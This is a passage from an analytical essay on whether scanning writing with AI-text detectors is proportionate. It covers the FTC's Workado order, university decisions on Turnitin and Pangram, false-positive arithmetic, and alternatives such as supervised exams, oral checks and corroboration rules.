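Consumer-protection law instead addresses vendors' exaggerated accuracy claims, which may lead deployers to trust a detector. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of advertising a detector as 98% accurate when independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. According to the FTC, Workado said it had developed the detector using material including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the model had been trained to classify only academic writing effectively.

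The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. The company may not claim that its detector is accurate unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence. It also had to notify eligible customers about the settlement and must report to the FTC on its compliance.

The order binds only Workado and does nothing for writers its detector had already flagged. An accused writer can still ask, as the FTC did, what evidence supports the detector's advertised accuracy on her kind of writing. A school that bought the detector because of its advertised accuracy should have asked this before accusing anyone.

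## When scanning is proportionate

A school can give every accused student a fair hearing and still have had no good reason to scan her essay. Scanning is proportionate if the good it does justifies what it costs writers. Four questions test this:

1. Is the aim legitimate?
2. Does scanning serve that aim?
3. Would something less intrusive serve it about as well?
4. Are the remaining costs to writers acceptable, given how much the aim matters?

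Courts in Canada, Germany and elsewhere ask similar questions when governments restrict people's rights. Scanning has to pass all four tests, so even a very important aim cannot justify a scan that does little to achieve it.

### The aims of scanning

Honest students have an interest in universities checking for AI-written work. Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026), in *Making AI work for students*, describe discussions that England's university regulator and the charity Advance HE held with nearly 100 students and more than 200 staff. Many students were frustrated that their universities seemed unable to tell human work from AI work, and some felt pressure to use AI because it seemed the most reliable way to get a good grade. Anh Do, in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, cites a survey in which the share of UK undergraduates who put AI text straight into their submissions rose from 3% in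 2024 to 12% in 2026.

Never checking for AI text also harms people. Such text can deceive newsletter subscribers and swamp magazine editors with submissions. A dishonest seller can use it to produce a thousand glowing reviews in an afternoon, which hurts shoppers and competitors.

### Five uses compared

| Use | Cost of a wrong flag | Less intrusive method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering product reviews | One hidden review | Checking that the reviewer bought the product | Proportionate if reviewers can get a person to look again |
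| Estimating the AI share of an anonymous collection | None to any individual | Asking writers, who may not answer honestly | Proportionate |
| Labelling a named author's post | Public loss of reputation | Asking the author | Proportionate only if someone promised human writing and the author can reply |
| Screening job letters | A lost job, often unexplained | An interview or short supervised task | Rarely proportionate |
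| Penalizing an exam essay | A failed course or expulsion | Supervision or an oral check | Not proportionate on a score alone |

A shop that uses a detector to remove fake reviews may hide an honest one that a customer had ChatGPT tidy and miss praise that a seller paid someone to write by hand, because the detector identifies machine-written text rather than fraud. Checking whether reviewers bought the product addresses the fraud more directly. Short reviews are another difficulty, since Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* reports that all three commercial detectors in Jabarian and Imas's tests lost accuracy on passages under 50 words. Even so, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the shop would hide only 100 of 10,000 human-written reviews, and it could restore any that their writers asked about. Closing reviewers' accounts on the same evidence would be much harder to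 justify.

Estimating how much of an anonymous collection is machine-written is the easiest use to justify, because the errors can be subtracted from the total:

AI share = (share flagged − FPR) / (detection rate − FPR)

If a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90% flags 12% of texts, the estimated share of AI texts is about 12.4%. If the false positive rate is really 2%, the estimate falls by only one percentage point. The method is unreliable when flags are rare. If 2% of texts were flagged, the same error would reduce the estimate from 1.1% to zero.

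Most of the rise in high-scoring submissions that Turnitin reported, from 3.3% in mid-2023 to about 15%, would remain after such a correction. If 1% of human papers scored that high in both periods, about 30% of the earlier high scores would be false positives, but only about 6% of the later ones. The scan stops being harmless if someone traces high scores to individual students.

When a journalist or platform labels a named author's post as AI-written, a mistake affects one identifiable person and may follow her for years. Readers' interest in not being misled justifies that risk mainly when she or her publisher promised human writing. A platform that publicly labeled every post would also be judging many authors who made no such promise. Before publishing a label, a journalist or platform can ask the author about the post in a single email.

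Scanning job application letters is usually unnecessary. An employer who needs a good writer will probably interview the finalists anyway, and could ask them to write for 20 minutes under supervision. Scanning can also do more harm than a single rejection, because a person whose natural style triggers a popular detector may be rejected by every employer that uses it. An employer that only wants to know how many applicants use AI could remove the names and scan the letters after filling the job.

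The reason for scanning is strongest for exam essays, because people rely on a qualification to judge what its holder can do. But scanning works poorly against students who plan ahead. Karr and colleagues put AI-written text through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detection, and the detectors then flagged fewer than 4% of the rewrites. The same detectors often flagged abstracts that a model had only improved, so honest editing carried a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion.

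Suppose 30 students in a class of 100 submit AI essays, half of those students use a humanizer, and the detector catches 90% of the plain AI essays and 4% of the humanized ones. It catches about 14 of the 30. Nearly one in five of the essays it passes is AI-written, so a teacher who treats a clean result as proof of honesty will be wrong about those essays. The students the detector misses are likely to be the ones who put the most effort into cheating.

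Human review makes high-stakes use of a detector easier to justify only if the reviewer has evidence besides the detector's score. For example, a lecturer who compares a flagged essay with the student's supervised writing can discover an error that they would miss by relying on the percentage alone.

### Universities that dropped detectors

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, four months after its launch. In *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), the university applied Turnitin's claimed 1% false-positive rate to the 75,000 papers it had submitted in 2022, and concluded that the detector could have wrongly labelled around 750 of them as AI-written. The university also complained that Turnitin had turned the feature on with less than 24 hours' notice and no way to disable it, and had not explained in detail how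 it worked.

Washington State University cancelled its contract in February 2026. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026), a memo from the provost's office, reports that Turnitin scanned 148,547 assessments in autumn 2024. Davis calculates that, at a false positive rate of 1%, Turnitin had probably flagged almost 1,485 of them wrongly. This assumes that students wrote all of them. If AI wrote a fifth, the figure would be about 1,190. This assumption affects Vanderbilt's estimate less, because nearly all its papers dated from before ChatGPT. Neither university counted actual false flags.

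At Davis, a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had offered a detector result without supporting evidence. The university's existing ban on accusations based only on a detector result protected these students from punishment, but they still spent months under accusation.

Some staff thought the university had reached the wrong conclusion. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the faculty senate's forum, objects that the memo blamed the software for a use the university had already prohibited. According to the post, some instructors had used the detector as a first check before spending time comparing an essay with a student's earlier work. The post also asks how the university had measured the student distress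 mentioned in the memo, and what would replace the tool in online, writing-heavy courses that cannot easily move to in-person tests. The published reply concedes that staff should have had more warning, but says only that replacement tools are still being discussed.

Other universities give shorter reasons. Token Runner quotes Yale's teaching centre as saying it "doesn't endorse the use of AI detection software", and Cornell as saying it is "unlikely that detection technologies will provide a workable solution". The University of Oxford's *The question of AI detection* states that the university endorses no detector for academic decisions. Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, reports that of nine South African universities, some have stopped using detectors and one never started.

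Some universities' decisions to drop Turnitin's tools had little to do with false positives. Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) attributes the university's non-renewal to changed contract terms. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reports that Southampton will leave Turnitin altogether because proposed terms would have let the company train AI services on students' work. Turnitin denies the accusation. Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) lists budget cuts, concerns about privacy and equity, and doubts about the tool as reasons.

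### Universities that kept or adopted them

The University of Chicago gives its instructors access to Pangram. Its guidance, *Navigating Academic Integrity in the AI Landscape*, relies on Jabarian and Imas's finding that Pangram outperformed its competitors, and suggests that scanning may deter misuse. Both researchers work at the university, and their test included no student essays, so the evidence for scanning students' work is weaker than the guidance implies.

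Chicago's guidance sets conditions that address several of the objections to scanning. Instructors should announce the scans in the syllabus, and a score is never enough for a finding. They should talk to the student and gather more information before they reach one. They can scan everyone's work, which guards against an instructor's bias, or only suspicious work, which feels less like surveillance. Instructors who run Pangram through the university's learning-management system can't choose, because it scans every submission.

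SUNY New Paltz's *Faculty* page keeps Turnitin as the only supported detector, on the grounds that it specializes in student writing, and advises against outside tools. Another good argument for this policy, which the page does not make, is that a suspicious lecturer whose university provides no detector may paste an essay into a free website with a worse error rate and no privacy contract, much as Ostovitz's teacher used a program her district had not bought. The University of Kansas's *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* describes Turnitin's result as "information, not an indictment".

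Institutions that publish a position on AI-text detectors more often reject them than allow them. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) coded 55 policy documents, 32 of which did not mention detection. Of the other 23, 16 rejected detectors, five allowed them only as an indicator, one relied on supervision or locked-down computers, and one, from United Arab Emirates University, required detectors. The collection leans towards the UK and includes nine documents from King's College London, so it cannot show how common each position is worldwide.

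A policy's popularity is also weak evidence that it is right. Ansari's case against detectors and Do's 61% error rate for second-language writers both rest largely on tests from 2023, while Chicago judged a newer product on newer results. Universities therefore disagree partly because they have different generations of software in mind.

### Alternatives and their costs

Supervision removes most of the need to guess who wrote an essay. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reports that England's regulator is urging universities to consider returning to in-person, closed-book exams. The *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment advice note*, official UK guidance for organizations that award qualifications, says only that short supervised assessments may reduce misuse in some cases.

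A study that Ansari describes suggests that supervision can make a large difference to exam results. In a compulsory undergraduate course with 1,066 students over five years, between 2.1% and 5.7% failed each year while the exam was a take-home that allowed AI. In 2025, a supervised exam with the same content and examiner replaced it, and 18.4% failed. The researchers do not attribute the whole rise to losing AI, since other things changed at the same time.

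Supervised exams test what a student can do in a few hours, so they are a poor substitute for a research essay. They can disadvantage second-language students and disabled students who need adjustments. Fleming and Harrison-Graves found that AI tools help some students in both groups to learn, and exams may take that support away. University Affairs' *Focusing on GenAI detection is a no-win approach for instructors* also warns that in-class exams have their own equity and inclusion problems.

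In an oral check, a student explains and defends choices she made in her essay, without a chatbot to answer for her. The check gives better evidence if examiners plan their questions and ask every student comparable ones. But Ansari cites a warning that replacing detectors with oral checks may exchange one bias for another, since a student who writes well in her second language may speak it hesitantly. Students who cannot fairly show their reasoning aloud could explain it in a supervised written exercise instead.

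Staff time is the other obstacle. Questioning 200 students for 15 minutes each takes 50 hours, or 100 with a second examiner. Questioning a random tenth of them would take one examiner five hours and could still deter cheating, because students wouldn't know in advance whether they would be chosen.

Disclosure statements are easy to require, but they depend on people filling them in. At one UK business school, 74% of students did not complete a compulsory declaration about AI, according to research Ansari cites. Some of them may have used no AI and seen nothing to declare. In a survey of 94 Brazilian law students, 71% said they did not indicate in their work when they had used AI. A declaration can also expose private information, for example if a student has to explain that she uses AI because of dyslexia. Students will have little reason to be candid if teachers mark them down for declaring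 AI use.

Redesigning tasks can make AI less useful, though often only for a while. FE Week's *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds* reports on a study in which 43 markers graded almost 1,000 scripts for qualifications usually taken at 16 to 18. The tasks most resistant to AI required learners to write for a specific audience, record an observation or reflect on their own work practice. Ansari calls such features "friction" because they make an AI answer harder to produce or worse, but don't verify who did the thinking. Ansari expects them to become less effective as models improve.

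One of Ansari's examples begins with an instruction to describe the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of social learning in 500 words, which a chatbot can do easily. Asking students to apply the theory to an unfamiliar case makes the task harder to complete with a chatbot. Adding a short oral defence gives real evidence of understanding but takes the staff time already described. Reflective tasks also reduce students' privacy because they invite students to write about illness, family or work.

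Unaided judgement requires no new system, but it is unreliable. Ansari cites a small experiment at two UK universities in which markers' accuracy at distinguishing human work from work with AI input ranged from 33% to 86%. Making the assignments more like real-world tasks did not help. Davis cites research in which even experts at spotting AI text wrongly accused human writers at least 4% of the time. That is higher than the false positive rate of 1% to 2% that Davis's memo gives as a reason to distrust Turnitin.

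### Whether removing the tool leaves only hunches

If a university removes its detector and changes nothing else, staff will still suspect students, and they will have one fewer way to find out when they are wrong. In the earlier example, a teacher suspected 100 essays, of which 25 were machine-written. A detector with a 1% FPR and a 90% detection rate would pass about 77 of them, and 97% of those would be the students' own work. If the teacher dropped her suspicion after a clean result, she would spare about 74 honest students an awkward meeting.

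This benefit disappears if cheating students use humanizers. Suppose all 25 did, and the detector caught 4% of them. About 98 essays would pass, and a quarter of them would be machine-written, the same share as before the scan, so the teacher would learn nothing from a clean result.

A university can also limit hunches by requiring corroboration. Washington State University's *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors* says that no single piece of evidence should stand alone, and that the hearing board looks for corroboration across several sources. This applies to an instructor's intuition as much as to a detector's score. The evidence might include references that don't exist, writing that differs sharply from the student's supervised work, or a student's inability to explain her own argument. The University of Minnesota calls a conversation about how the student worked the most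 effective way to determine AI's role, although it cites no test of this. Without a rule on corroboration, turning off the detector would leave students more exposed to teachers' biases about whom to suspect.

### Ban, prompt or evidence

Some arguments for banning detectors might hold even if detectors were accurate. Bowdoin College's *The Case Against AI Detectors* argues that detectors are unreliable and biased, and better software could weaken both arguments. It also argues that detection creates distrust and anxiety, which a perfect detector might do too. Aformeziem takes a more conditional view, asking universities to stop using detectors as primary evidence until they have been independently validated.

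The strongest argument for a ban is that staff can't be trusted not to rely too heavily on a score. Washington State's failed cases are good evidence for this, since instructors kept submitting detector results with nothing else to support them after the university had told them not to. But the university could have dealt with these cases by rejecting such complaints before they reached a student, while letting other instructors keep the checkpoint, so the cases don't show that the problem can't be fixed.

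A more permissive position allows a flag to start a conversation but not to count towards a finding. Do writes that a score "can justify a closer look, never a verdict". *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* also argues for responsible use over outright bans, with rules agreed by the whole institution instead of decisions by individual instructors. Mills writes in *A brief update* that she still uses detection in her teaching, along with evidence of students' writing process, and may meet a student before giving a grade. In autumn 2025 she saw significantly more essays flagged and wondered whether a change in Turnitin's software had caused false positives, which could have led a teacher who penalized every flag to punish students wrongly.

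This position depends on the conversation being quick and open-minded. At a false positive rate of 1%, Washington State's scans in one term would have led to as many as 1,485 conversations with students who had done their own work, or about 370 hours at 15 minutes each. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, they would have led to about 15. A student who knows that a detector flagged her work may not find the meeting friendly, so a low error rate matters even when no penalty follows directly.

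A third group would count the score as evidence if the detector stayed under a strict cap on false positives. The method is Jabarian and Imas's policy cap, and Chicago Booth reports that they also want regular audits with published results. Ansari describes a related proposal by Curtis, who would use imperfect detectors as one layer of evidence to enforce rules that permit limited AI use. Curtis worries that universities will otherwise have to choose between supervised exams and unrestricted AI use.

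The cap approach assumes that an error rate measured on other people applies to the accused writer. Garland recommends checking false-positive rates for different groups and types of assignment before using a detector. This would help, but a student can still differ from her group. Suppose a panel is 60% sure from other evidence that a student broke the rules. If the detector catches 90% of AI essays and would flag 5% of those she writes herself, a flag should raise the panel's confidence to about 96%. If it would flag 45% of her own essays, a flag should raise that confidence only to 75%. The panel could roughly estimate her false-positive rate by scanning several pieces she wrote under supervision. If the detector flagged even one, the panel would have a strong reason to discount the original score, but a few clean results could not establish that her rate was low.
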